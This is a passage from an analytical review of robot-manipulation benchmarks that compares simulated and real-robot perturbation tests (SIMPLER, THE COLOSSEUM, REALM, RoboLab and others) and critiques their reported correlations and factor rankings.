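One weakness of the close match is that the robot figures of 4% and 25% can't come from the runs behind the factor ranking. In those runs, the two policies lost 38.9 and 16.7 points with new table textures, an average of 27.8, and no mixture of 4 and 25 can average more than 25. The figures must come from other trials or a different calculation.

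The averages also hide a disagreement about the individual policies. The physical textures in the earlier robot study were patterned papers, so the simulated pattern is the fairest match for them. It cost the policy without augmentation 22 points in simulation, against 39 on the robot. The augmented policy lost 28 points in simulation and 17 on the robot. The averages are 25 and 28, which looks like close agreement, but the simulator has the wrong policy as the more sensitive one. (If the robot labels are swapped, it has the right one.)

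### Predicting the effect of a wrapped arm

For the five factors, the robot results came first, but Li and colleagues also made one prediction in simulation before testing it on the robot. While tuning the simulated arm's colours, they noticed that Octo-Base was very sensitive to them and that RT-1-X, an RT-1 model trained on the same data from many kinds of robot, was less so. To test this, they wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper and had both policies try to pick up the Coke can.

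| Success rate | Simulation, range over arm colours | Robot, normal arm | Robot, wrapped arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 50.7–65.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Octo-Base | 0–29.3% | 29.3% | 0% |

Li and colleagues count this as a success, since Octo-Base failed every trial and RT-1-X still succeeded in about half. Octo-Base lost 100% of its normal success rate and RT-1-X lost 32%, but in percentage points the losses are closer, at 29.3 for Octo-Base and 24.0 for RT-1-X. If each rate comes from 75 trials, the usual number for this task, the standard error of the difference between the two losses is about 9 points, so the robot data don't show that Octo-Base lost more points.

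Octo-Base's success rate could fall by at most 29.3 points, so we can't know how far a stronger policy with the same sensitivity would have fallen. The result supports the narrower prediction that Octo-Base could fail completely when the arm looked unfamiliar. The simulated range for RT-1-X is less accurate. It spans 15 points, while wrapping the real arm lowered its success rate by 24.

This test compares two policies under one factor, so it can't show whether the arm's appearance matters more than, say, the camera pose. In the published abstract, Li and colleagues conclude that SIMPLER evaluations reflect individual policies' sensitivity to various changes in the scene. The wrapped-arm test supports that conclusion in a way the five-factor comparison can't, because nobody knew the robot result in advance. It also drew attention to the arm's own colour, which the earlier robot study hadn't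 tested. A team might not think to test that factor, and here the researchers did so because of problems with the rendering.

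## The COLOSSEUM study: four tasks copied from simulation to a real robot

THE COLOSSEUM covers more factors than the SIMPLER study, but its robot check compares two separately trained policies instead of running one policy in both settings. Pumacay and colleagues summarize the check with an R² of 0.614 between simulated and real results. They computed R² separately within each factor, so the figure doesn't measure whether simulated and real tests rank the factors in the same order.

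### The benchmark

The benchmark uses 20 tasks from RLBench, a collection of 100 simulated tasks. They range from opening a drawer, which takes fewer than 100 steps, to emptying a dishwasher, which can take more than 1,000. Six of the 14 perturbation factors change the colour, texture or size of the object the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, or of the object that receives it, such as the rack. The others are light colour, table colour, table texture, background texture, distractors, camera pose, and the objects' friction and mass. Each policy learned from 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task, then attempted 25 episodes of each task under each applicable factor.

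PerAct, the policy in the robot check, combines colour and depth images into a 3D grid of a million small cubes covering a cubic metre of workspace. From this grid and the instruction, it chooses the gripper's next key pose, such as just above a block, and a motion planner moves the arm there. In simulation, PerAct coped well with moved cameras because it rebuilds much the same grid from any known viewpoint. Its performance fell more with distractors and with new colours for the objects, table and light. RT-1, which uses flat images, was by contrast hurt most by moved cameras.

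### Rebuilding the tasks

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four tasks with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects: pushing a block onto a target, putting a chess pawn on its square, fitting a square ring over a peg, and scooping up a cube with a spatula. They used a Franka Panda arm, as in the simulator, and one depth camera on a tripod. An operator recorded five demonstrations per task by marking key positions with a handheld controller.

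The researchers trained one PerAct policy on these 20 real demonstrations and another on the same four tasks in simulation. The policy for the real robot trained for 200,000 steps on one sample at a time, and the simulation policy for 50,000 steps on four at a time, so both processed 200,000 samples. They don't report the number of simulated demonstrations. Because the policies were trained separately, their results could disagree because of the training as well as the simulator. Differences between simulated and real control probably matter less than usual, though, because PerAct only chooses target poses and leaves the movement between them to a planner.

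The physical changes were a small sample of the simulated ones:

| Factor | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 20 colours | Red and blue printing filament |
| Object texture | 213 textures | Two printed textures |
| Object size | A continuous range that depends on the object | Two extra prints, 20% smaller and 20% larger |
| Light colour | Random colour for three lights, each channel at most half of full strength | One colour-changing spotlight |
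| Table colour | 20 colours | Two table mats |
| Table and background texture | 213 textures | Two mats or wallpapers for each |
| Distractors | Drawn from 78 object models, within set areas | Extra objects on the table |
| Camera pose | Three cameras, shifted by up to 0.1 (10 cm if the unit is metres) per axis and slightly turned | Front camera at two new spots, recalibrated each time |

The real perturbations match the simulated ones only by type. Li and colleagues found that patterned table textures hurt far more than plain colours, so two mats could easily give a milder or harsher result than the average of 213 simulated textures. The simulator only enlarges the square ring, by up to half, while one of the two real prints is smaller than the original. Pumacay and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only two variants per factor and had trouble reproducing the exact poses and movements.

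### What happened on the robot

The COLOSSEUM study tested each policy in its own environment, with three runs of ten episodes per condition. It also plots results for individual tasks, which suggests that each run had ten episodes of every task, or 120 episodes in total for a factor that applies to all four tasks. The two policies' success rates were 6.67 points apart in the nominal condition and less than 5 points apart under new object textures, light colours, table colours, table textures and distractors.

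Changing the colour of the handled object cut the robot's success rate by 82.6% relative to the nominal rate. The robot often failed to find a way to grasp an object in an unfamiliar colour. Changing the object's size raised success by 4.34%.

Losing 19 of 23 successes is a fall of 82.6%, and gaining one is a rise of 4.3%. So if both percentages cover the same tasks, the robot probably had 23 successes in the nominal condition, or a multiple of 23. The gain from changing the size would then be one extra success for every 23, which could easily be chance. The loss from changing the colour is far too large to be chance, although it was measured with only two colours of filament.

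### What each R² compares

For each factor, Pumacay and colleagues plotted simulated against real success rates, fitted a straight line and computed R². R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven factors: background texture, distractors, table colour (the highest), light colour, and the colour, texture and size of the receiving object. It was between 0.46 and 0.52 for the colour of the handled object, table texture and camera pose. The headline figure of 0.614, printed with a bar over the R, is probably the average over the factors.

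Pumacay and colleagues count the seven high values as 7 of 14 factors, but they probably tested only 12 on the real robot. Their list of physical changes doesn't include friction or mass, and the first version of the paper, which had only 12 factors, gives the same robot results and counts "7 out of 12".

Each point in these plots is a result for one task. A high R² for table colour therefore means that the tasks that went well on the robot with a new table colour also tended to go well in simulation with a new table colour. It doesn't show whether table colour hurts more than light colour in either place. An invented example shows how far apart these questions are:

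| Success rate (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light, real | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Dimmer light, simulated | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Distractors, real | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Distractors, simulated | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 37.5 |

R² is 1 for both factors because the simulated rates lie on a straight line when plotted against the real ones. But distractors do more harm than dimmer light on the robot, and less harm in simulation. A simulator that ranks the factors backwards would therefore still have an average R² of 1.

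Differences in task difficulty also raise these R² values, as they do pooled correlations, even when a perturbation has no effect. The R² without any perturbation would show how much of the agreement comes from task difficulty, but Pumacay and colleagues don't report it in their text.

#### Which points enter

The text and the figure caption seem inconsistent about which data points were used to calculate each R². In the text, every run of every task is a point, which makes 12 points for a factor that applies to all four tasks. The caption's wording, "data points from one run for each task", could mean only four.

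The receiving object's texture and size help to settle this. In the simulator, these factors apply to only two of the four tasks, the ring and the spatula. One run per task would give two points, and a line always passes exactly through two points, so R² would be 1. The reported values are no higher than 0.94. The text is therefore probably right, and the caption probably means that each point is one run of one task. (The caption also mentions an R² "for each task", which must be a slip, since all the reported values are for factors.)

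The twelve data points are still weaker evidence than they seem. Run 1 in simulation has no particular connection to run 1 on the robot, so the three runs of a task are little more than three noisy measurements of the same success rate, and the comparison is really between four tasks. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach an R² of at least 0.74 about one time in seven. Noise also lowers R², because each run has ten episodes and a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would score below 1.

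The evidence is even weaker for factors with only two tasks. Their points form two clusters, so R² will be high whenever one task is much easier than the other both in simulation and on the robot. R² would be just as high if the easy task in simulation were the hard one on the robot, because it doesn't show the sign of the correlation.

The text gives no R² for the texture and size of the handled object, but the average limits how high they can be. If 0.614 is the mean of 12 values, they sum to about 7.37. The ten factors with a stated range contribute at least 6.82, so the two missing values average at most about 0.3. For object texture, the average success rates of the two policies were within 5 points of each other, but the simulator was apparently poor at predicting which tasks would suffer.

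### How far the rankings can be compared

Pumacay and colleagues chart the robot's success rate under each factor but don't list the rates, and the text gives the size of the change for only two factors. They do list simulated rates for each task, but these are for the PerAct policy trained on all 20 tasks, not the four-task policy that they compared with the robot. Averaging them over the four rebuilt tasks gives a rough simulated ranking. The second column below is a new calculation from the listed rates, comparing each factor with the nominal rate on the tasks where it applied.

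| Factor | Simulated change, 20-task policy (points) | Reported for the robot | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled object, colour | −21 | −82.6% of nominal | 0.46–0.52 |
| Handled object, texture | −20 | Within 5 points of simulation | Not stated |
| Table texture | −18 | Within 5 points of simulation | 0.46–0.52 |
| Table colour | −14 | Within 5 points of simulation | 0.94 |
| Camera pose | −8 | Not stated | 0.46–0.52 |
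| Light colour | −7 | Within 5 points of simulation | 0.74–0.94 |
| Distractors | −5 | Within 5 points of simulation | 0.74–0.94 |
| Receiving object, size | −4 | Not stated | 0.74–0.94 |
| Handled object, size | −2 | +4.34% of nominal | Not stated |
| Receiving object, texture | +4 | Not stated | 0.74–0.94 |
| Background texture | +7 | Not stated | 0.74–0.94 |
| Receiving object, colour | +8 | Not stated | 0.74–0.94 |

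In the robot column, "simulation" means the four-task simulated policy.

The simulated and real results agree that changing the handled object's colour does much more harm than changing its size, though this comparison covers only one of 66 pairs of factors. Colour is also the most harmful factor in the simulated ranking, but the text describes the drop on the real robot only as substantial, not as the largest.

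Some other pairs of factors can also be ordered. If two factors each have a real rate within 5 points of the simulated one, and their simulated rates differ by more than 10 points, they must have the same order on the robot. If the four-task policy behaved like the 20-task one, table texture would therefore be more harmful on the robot than light colour or distractors, and the order of the others would remain open. But the two policies may well differ, since the 20-task policy learned five times as many tasks.

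The simulated ranking is also uncertain. With 25 episodes per task, the standard error of the difference between two four-task averages is about 5 or 6 points, so chance could easily explain the order of neighbouring factors. The gains at the bottom of the table may also be chance, or the 20-task policy's nominal results may have been low by chance.

In simulation, changing object size appears nearly harmless on average, but that average combines a rise in success from 24% to 68% on the block task with a fall from 44% to 0% on the chess task. The block result is also suspect, because the benchmark's list of settings gives no size change for the block. Without the block task, new object sizes lower simulated success by 17 points, about as much as new table textures. At least for these four tasks, the claim by Pumacay and colleagues that object size matters less in both environments may therefore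 depend on one doubtful result.

### The check on combined perturbations

Pumacay and colleagues also tested whether their perturbations resemble the disorder of an ordinary room. They set up a workbench, a dining table and a study table, each of which differed from the training scene in several ways. They compared each scene with a combination of the benchmark's perturbations by having the PerAct policy push a block to a target, with five trials of ten episodes in each setting.

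The COLOSSEUM paper reports R² values of 0.75 and 0.83 for two of the combinations and calls the correlation significant. The appendix lists a third value, 0.01, along with the trial results. The last column below is recalculated from those results and doesn't appear in the paper.

| Combination | Benchmark perturbations, success per trial (%) | Realistic scene, success per trial (%) | Published "correlation" | Recalculated r |
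|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, object size | 30, 30, 20, 30, 10 | 10, 0, 10, 10, 30 | 0.75 | −0.87 |
| Distractors, light colour | 70, 60, 70, 70, 50 | 50, 40, 50, 40, 50 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Light colour, table texture, distractors, object size | 30, 40, 40, 40, 30 | 30, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 0.83 | −0.91 |

The published values are the squares of the recalculated correlations, all three of which are negative. In the two "strong" cases, trials with higher success rates under the benchmark's perturbations are paired with trials with lower success rates in the realistic scene.

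The trials with staged perturbations were not paired with the trials on the workbench, so the correlation depends on the order in which someone wrote the results down. If the same five results in the last list were ordered 10, 30, 30, 20, 10, r would be +0.91. The negative sign therefore doesn't mean that the two kinds of scene disagree.

The average success rates are more informative:

| Combination | Benchmark perturbations | Realistic scene |
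|---|---|---|
| Distractors, object size | 24% | 12% |
| Light colour, table texture, distractors, object size | 36% | 20% |
| Distractors, light colour | 64% | 46% |

The three combinations rank in the same order in both columns, and the realistic scenes were harder by 12 to 18 points for every combination. This is limited support for the benchmark, though better than the published correlations, because three items would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and with 50 episodes per cell, only the combination of distractors and light colour differs clearly from the other two. Oddly, four changes did less harm than two of the same changes, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

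Neither column seems to come from a simulator. The appendix describes the check among the real-robot experiments, and the policy it tested was trained on the real demonstrations. The main text is less clear, since it describes the combinations as derived from THE COLOSSEUM. If both columns come from physical tests, the check shows whether staged perturbations are about as hard as natural ones, but it can't support the claim that simulated results predict real ones.

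### The 2026 successor

Two members of the original team, Ishika Singh and Jesse Thomason, also worked on a new version of the benchmark, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026). It increased the number of tasks to 28 and the number of factors to 19, added two-armed tasks, and moved to a faster simulator to run 200 episodes for each task and factor. *Colosseum V2* lists several limits of the first version, including the small number of episodes and the focus on policies that predict key poses. The list doesn't mention the R² analysis or the combined check. Another original author, Dieter Fox, co-wrote the position paper in which Yang and colleagues call on benchmark developers to quantify how well simulated and real performance align.

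The new robot check uses different tasks and a different policy, so it is not a replication. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT, a small policy that predicts short sequences of movements, on 60 demonstrations for each of five real tasks, such as lifting a cube and taking a dish from a rack. They tested it in the nominal condition and under six changes: object size, object colour, background colour, light colour, table colour and a missing instruction. The first robot check included all of these changes except background colour and the missing instruction. They ran 20 trials for each task and condition, or 700 in total. Their simulated policies learned from 100 demonstrations per task, so the check again appears to compare separately trained policies.

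This time there was one R², computed over all 35 combinations of task and condition, and it was 0.49. The fitted line was

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1

so a task with 20% success on the robot would have about 32% in simulation, and one with 80% would have about 84%. The slope is positive, which makes the corresponding r about 0.70. Unlike the R² values in the first study, this one does include differences between factors. It also includes differences between tasks, though, and a single pooled number can't separate the two.

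Morgan and colleagues also divided each success rate by the nominal one to measure how much of its ability the policy kept. On this measure, simulation and the robot differed by 12.3 percentage points on average, and they conclude that the simulator preserves the relative effects of the perturbations well. In simulation, visual changes reduced the single-arm ACT policy's success rate by about 29% on average. An error of 12 points should usually be small enough to distinguish a severe factor from a harmless one, but not to rank two factors with similar effects. Agreement is also easy to get on one of the six changes, missing or altered instructions. ACT hardly reacted to this change in simulation, probably because it ignores the instruction, and a robot policy that does the same would agree with the simulator on that factor however realistic the images are.

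## Tests on general-purpose vision-language-action models

SIMPLER and COLOSSEUM ran their real-robot checks with RT-1 and PerAct, which are old policies for this field. The newer benchmark by Morgan and colleagues targets VLAs, but they ran ACT on their robot, which is not a VLA. A VLA's broader training may well give it different weaknesses from RT-1's, and different simulator errors may affect it.

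### REALM: the same perturbations for three VLAs

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran three VLAs through the same tasks and perturbations in simulation and on a real robot. The models were π0 and π0-FAST from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from NVIDIA. π0 produces a short stretch of smooth movement all at once, while π0-FAST produces it token by token, as a language model produces text. All three were further trained on DROID, a large open dataset of demonstrations on one standard setup, a Franka arm with one camera on a stand and another on the wrist.

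Sedlacek and colleagues used a real scene in their own laboratory that none of the models had trained on. The simulated scene was a digital cousin of it, similar but not an exact copy. They tuned the simulated joints on three recorded movements but did not match textures, because they considered the rendering good enough. They ran seven tasks under five visual and behavioural perturbations, giving nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real attempts. Each VLA had the same weights in both settings, as in the SIMPLER study.

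Each attempt received a progress score between 0 and 1. For putting an object in a container, reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, moving it close to the container and getting it inside are worth 0.2 each. Graded scores reduce the number of trials needed, but here a perturbation that spoils only the final placement looks mild because the run still scores 0.8.

Sedlacek and colleagues report a strong Pearson correlation between simulated and real progress, both overall and within each perturbation (p < 0.001 in every setting). They also report a low MMRV, but they calculate it across the three models, not across the perturbations.

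The p-value gives little information about how strong the correlation is. If each point is one model on one task, a perturbation has 21 points and r must exceed about 0.67 to reach p < 0.001, but if each point is one pair of attempts, the threshold is below 0.3. Differences between models and tasks also raise the correlation within a perturbation, as they did in THE COLOSSEUM. GR00T made much less progress than the other two models, so a simulator that reproduced only this gap would get a positive r under every perturbation.

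REALM still gives better evidence than THE COLOSSEUM, because its points also lie close to the line where simulated and real progress are equal. If they lay exactly on that line, the simulator would rank the perturbations correctly. Small offsets from the line could still reverse the order of two perturbations with similar effects, as they did for the invented simulator X.

Ranking the perturbations would require each model's average progress on the real robot under each one. Sedlacek and colleagues plot the paired results as points, but they don't tabulate those averages or compare how the five perturbations rank in simulation and on the robot.

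The data could probably settle only part of that order anyway. Nearly 800 pairs is about 50 for each model and perturbation. If single attempts have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is a guess, an average over 50 has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.07. The robot results could then order two perturbations for a model with any confidence only if they were about 0.14 apart. In REALM's larger simulated benchmark, moving the object was the second most harmful of 15 perturbations, and it lowered the progress of both π models by 0.12.

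#### The attention comparison

Sedlacek and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of visual differences between simulation and reality. They replayed one real robot trajectory in simulation, fed both videos to π0, and compared its attention maps, which show how strongly the part of the network that produces movements draws on each patch of the image. The cosine similarity between the real and simulated maps was 0.85, where 1 means identical, averaged over about 280 frames and all the layers and heads of that part. They take this to suggest that rendered images don't drastically change the model's predictions.

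The figure is hard to interpret because the study gives no baseline, such as the similarity between attention maps for real frames from two different scenes. Attention values are never negative, so even unrelated maps have some similarity. Two random maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75, though unrelated attention maps would probably score lower because real ones are more concentrated. The result also covers only one model and one trajectory, with no perturbation. At most, it suggests that π0 attends to roughly the same places in both kinds of image. It can't show that a new tablecloth would shift the model's attention equally in both.

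### The simulated ranking and a later robot test

REALM has 15 perturbations in all, 14 of them from the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues. Sedlacek and colleagues ranked them in simulation, using ten tasks and 25 attempts for each combination of model, task and perturbation. Their measure is the root mean squared deviation:

RMSD(p) = √( (1/MT) Σ_m Σ_t (r_p − r_default)² )

Here r_p is the average progress of model m on task t under perturbation p, r_default is the same average in the nominal condition, M is 3 and T is 10. Normalising the values for each model then gave the ranking.

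An unseen object hurt performance most, followed by a changed object pose and then distractors. Instructions that required knowledge of the world or of human needs ranked fourth and fifth. Moving the external camera ranked eighth, changing the object's mass eleventh, and changing the lighting fourteenth. Blur and contrast ranked last.

Squaring the differences removes their sign, so improvements count as harm, as they did with the absolute changes in the SIMPLER study. For example, moving the camera sometimes improved the progress of both π models. Squaring also makes noise look like an effect. With 25 attempts per average and the same guess of 0.35 for the standard deviation, a perturbation that did nothing would still have an RMSD of about 0.1. The four purely visual perturbations all had RMSDs of at least 0.12, so the mildest, lighting and blur, may have had very little effect.

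The ranking is also an average over models with different weaknesses. Changed instructions hurt π0 much more than π0-FAST, and Sedlacek and colleagues say that GR00T's progress was too low for its sensitivities to be informative. A π0-FAST developer who followed the average would give language more attention than that model needs.

Even so, REALM's ranking broadly agrees with the robot results reported six months later in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, where unseen objects hurt performance most, followed by layout, language and visual changes. The corresponding perturbations in REALM fall in the same order, since every purely language-based change ranked between fourth and thirteenth. Two random orderings of four groups would match one time in 24. The two studies used different sets of models, so the match is more encouraging for general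 claims about VLAs but less useful for checking any one model.

The later study also ran REALM and, as described earlier, found that the four factors ranked in the same order there as on the robot, before any adaptation. With nine tasks and five trials per combination, the study ran 45 robot trials for each policy and factor, about as many as in REALM's own check.

### Perturbations in simulation, policies on the robot

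Several benchmarks from 2026 perturb the scene only in simulation and use real-robot data to compare how policies rank instead. In one of them, RoboLab, Yang and colleagues varied lighting, textures, object positions and cameras on two simple tasks that involve putting a banana in a bowl. The table averages their published rates over the variants of each factor (four for lighting, three distances for object pose).

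| Simulated success (%) | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 97 | 88 | 19 |
| Table texture | 88 | 60 | 23 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Object pose | 84 | 43 | 20 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Moving the wrist camera hurt all three policies most. Lighting changes hurt π0.5 and π0-FAST least but were the second most harmful perturbation for π0, which succeeded in 70% of trials in dim light and in none with strong shadows or overexposure. According to the paper's text, the models kept 90–100% success under lighting changes, but its table supports this only for π0.5.

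The claim that new backgrounds and table textures reduce success by less than 5% is also doubtful. The results table doesn't include success rates under nominal conditions. π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time with new backgrounds, so if the claim were true, its nominal success rate would be below 90%, and all four lighting changes would have improved its performance.

For real-robot results, Yang and colleagues used existing scores from RoboArena. Four policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in RoboArena, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00, though a random order would match one time in 24. Pearson r was only 0.68, but RoboArena's scores are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, so there was no reason to expect a linear relationship. Neither correlation shows whether the wrist camera matters as much on a real arm as in simulation.

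Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, built a much larger collection, with more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. For picking up objects, they found a Pearson r of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated success and real results from 752 RoboArena picking tasks. These high correlations suggest that the simulation is useful for choosing between policies. But the real tasks did not replicate the simulated ones, and the real scores used RoboArena's partial-success criterion, so the correlation concerns general picking ability. For opening and closing furniture, which had fewer real trials, the correlations were positive but more uncertain.

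Kim and colleagues ran their perturbation tests only in simulation. Changing the light intensity had little effect on π0.5, which they attribute to image augmentation in training. Starting the arm away from its usual position lowered success. Covering the wrist camera reduced π0.5's success to 2%, and covering the external camera reduced it to 20%. When instructions used phrases common in DROID, π0 was within 1% of π0.5, but with other phrases it was 14% behind. A tester who words the instruction differently in simulation and on the robot could therefore introduce a perturbation without noticing.

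Tests in two simulators with different scenes both found that VLAs trained on DROID depend heavily on the wrist camera. This would be simple to test on a real robot by remounting the camera at a measured angle and rerunning the same tasks. Covering the camera isn't a substitute for moving it, because covering it removes all its information.

*RoboDojo* has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks and provides one interface for running 30 policies on both. Twelve of the simulated tasks vary the background, lighting, clutter and objects, with up to 25 clutter objects on the table. The real test station standardises the lighting and workspace layout so that policies from different laboratories face the same conditions. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means the real tests can't show whether lighting changes that hurt a policy in simulation also hurt it on the robot. *RoboDojo* also provides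 3,500 simulated demonstrations for training, so a good score in simulation partly reflects adaptation to the simulator.

### Ten thousand robot trials

The largest set of real-robot perturbation results comes from Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA whose language model has seven billion parameters, entirely on simulated demonstrations and ran it on a real two-armed robot. The five tasks were ringing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles.

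They mainly wanted to know which simulator settings are most helpful to vary at random during training, a technique called domain randomization. They tested every version of the policy on the robot in a base condition and under four changes, one at a time: new table textures, new lights, new objects, and two, four or eight distractors. Each version went through 1,560 real trials, including 360 for each type of change.

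The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks, calculated from the published counts.

| Real success (%) | No randomization | Distractors randomized | All five settings randomized | Reinforcement learning with randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base condition | 12.5 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| New lighting | 8.8 | 8.7 | 44.8 | 50.8 |
| New objects | 8.5 | 7.2 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| New table texture | 5.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 43.8 |
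| Distractors | 4.3 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 30.8 |

The policy in the last column also learned by trial and error in simulation. Distractors hurt both strong policies most, and lighting hurt them least, as Jin and colleagues conclude. In the third column, the 21-point gap between these two factors has a standard error of about 3, so it isn't due to chance. The results for new objects and new table textures are too close to rank. Distractors also did the most harm when the policy had trained on plainer images, or in a simulator with almost no gravity or friction.

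The second column gives reason for caution about policies trained in simulation. Randomizing only the distractors in training moved them from the most harmful factor to the least harmful. Success rates were below 10%, so this could partly be chance, but it is what one would expect if the ranking depended on what the policy was trained on.

The factor that hurts a policy most may not be the one most worth randomizing. Randomizing distractors alone raised the policy's overall real success from 7.2% to 8.4%, while randomizing table height raised it to 26.6%, although table height was not one of the perturbations on the robot. The real table and camera were probably never exactly where the simulator had them, and this training made the policy tolerate the mismatch. As in the case from Zha and colleagues, giving extra data to the most harmful factor would have been a poor choice.

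The study by Jin and colleagues comes close to showing whether simulated and real tests agree. They also perturbed one factor at a time in simulation, with the same policies, and both sets of tests included lighting, textures and distractors. But they published only one simulated success rate for each task and version, pooled over the factors. The separate results for each factor, which they must have collected, could provide one of the best-powered comparisons of simulated and real rankings, at least for those three factors.

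The pooled rates suggest that simulated and real tests rank policies similarly. For stacking bowls, simulated and real success have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across the ten policy versions with different randomization. But the success rates can differ widely. The version with everything randomized hit the block with the hammer in 49% of simulated trials and 11.5% of real ones.

### Which older findings carry over

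The ranking of factors varies between tests. Each row lists the most harmful factor first, and the row for REALM includes only five of its 15 perturbations.

| Study | Tested | Policy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Robot | RT-1 | Camera, table texture, distractors, lighting, background |
| *RoboSnap* | Robot | π0.5 | Arm's starting position, camera, object pose, table texture, lighting, distractors |
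| Jin and colleagues | Robot | OpenVLA-OFT, all settings randomized | Distractors, table texture, new objects, lighting |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Robot | Five VLAs | Unseen objects, layout, language, blur and light colour |
| Sedlacek and colleagues | Simulation | Three VLAs | Unseen objects, object pose, distractors, external camera, lighting |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulation | π0.5 | Wrist camera, object pose, external camera and background (tied), table texture, lighting |

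Lighting has the most consistent effect across tests. It was mild for RT-1 and is the least harmful perturbation, or close to it, in every VLA ranking, both in simulation and on the robot. Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that this robustness comes from the variety of visual conditions in DROID and from the pretrained vision-language models. Lighting was among the three worst factors for the smaller policies in THE COLOSSEUM, which had neither advantage. VLAs can still be sensitive to lighting, as π0's failures under strong light in RoboLab show.

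Table texture seems to have become less important. RT-1 lost 39 points on the robot when the texture changed, almost as many as when the camera moved, but texture ranked fourth of six factors for π0.5 in *RoboSnap* and fifth of six in RoboLab. However, patterned cloths hurt RT-1 far more than plain ones, and *RoboSnap* used a single tablecloth in all its trials, so texture might have ranked higher there with a different cloth.

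Camera pose still matters, but its effect depends on which camera moves. RT-1's images came only from the robot's head, so turning the head left the policy with no familiar view. A DROID policy still has its usual wrist view when its external camera moves. In RoboLab, moving the external camera hurt π0.5 no more than changing the background did, while moving the wrist camera clearly hurt it most. Teams relying on the older studies' finding that camera pose hurts most should check which camera was moved.

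Distractors are at the top of one robot ranking and at the bottom of another. *RoboSnap* added cubes and fruit to the table for a π0.5 model with broad pretraining on real data, while Jin and colleagues added up to eight objects for a policy that had learned the tasks only in simulation. The amount of clutter, its position and the training data all differ, so the studies can't show which difference caused the disagreement. They do show that the rank of distractors for one policy can't be assumed to hold for another.

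Changes to the object or its position are among the most harmful perturbations in most of the VLA studies that include them. The SIMPLER comparison included neither. This may be the most important difference for someone choosing what to test, because agreement between simulated and real tests on lighting and textures covers only factors that matter less.

Changing the arm's starting position was the most harmful factor for π0.5 on *RoboSnap*'s real robot, and it also lowered π0.5's success in the simulations by Kim and colleagues, where lighting barely mattered. The two studies used different robots, tasks and versions of π0.5, so this is only a hint that simulated and real-robot tests agree.

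*A Practical Recipe* retested both SIMPLER and REALM on newer VLAs. REALM's ranking of the factors held up. SIMPLER's good agreement with real-robot tests for RT-1 did not carry over to the VLAs, for which it exaggerated the harm of visual changes. One possible reason is that the original SIMPLER supports only one camera view, as Sedlacek and colleagues point out, whereas DROID policies expect two.

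## Predicting sensitivity with edited images and learned video models

Physics simulators require rebuilding the scene before perturbing it, and their rendered images can mislead a policy, as SIMPLER's did with VLAs. Two newer approaches start from real photographs of the robot's workspace. One edits the photographs to show a new condition and measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. The other gives the initial photographs to a video model, which generates what the cameras would record as the policy moves the arm.

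### Scoring edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues call their version of the first approach RoboART. It needs the policy's training images, its success rate in the nominal condition, and access to the network's internal values. The robot doesn't have to run under any perturbed condition.

1. An image-editing model changes photographs from the start of episodes that the policy did not train on, following a written instruction such as "add a person to the image". It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the best one or discards the photograph if none shows the change.
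2. The policy's network turns each edited image into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the rest of the network chooses a movement.
3. The program computes an anomaly score for each image. This is the average of (1 − cosine similarity) between its embedding and those of the k most similar training images.
4. Images that score above a threshold τ count as anomalies, and the predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of anomalies.

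The threshold τ is chosen so that the share of unedited photographs that count as anomalies roughly matches the policy's failure rate in the nominal condition. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of the photographs should score above τ. With 70 photographs, τ is the 47th lowest score, which leaves 23 above it. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light then score above τ, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

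The method therefore assumes that a policy fails when the scene is unfamiliar. The threshold makes the number of anomalies match the number of nominal failures, but the anomalies may not be the cases that fail. A policy that fails one time in three because its gripper slips would get the same threshold as one that fails equally often because of unusual scenes.

### How well the predictions held up

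Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies trained on the same demonstrations. One was a diffusion policy, which generates each short stretch of movement by removing noise from a random one. The other was a hybrid that used a conventional planner to approach the object, then switched to learned movements near it. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials.

They then ran each policy at least 20 times under each of 12 conditions, for more than 500 trials in all. The conditions were red, green and blue light; red, green and blue table coverings; two trash cans; a laptop; a candle; a person standing close to the table; and a different table height. Each prediction used 100 edited images. The program imitated the new table height by zooming in on the table.

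| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Spearman correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real photographs | 20 points | 21 points |
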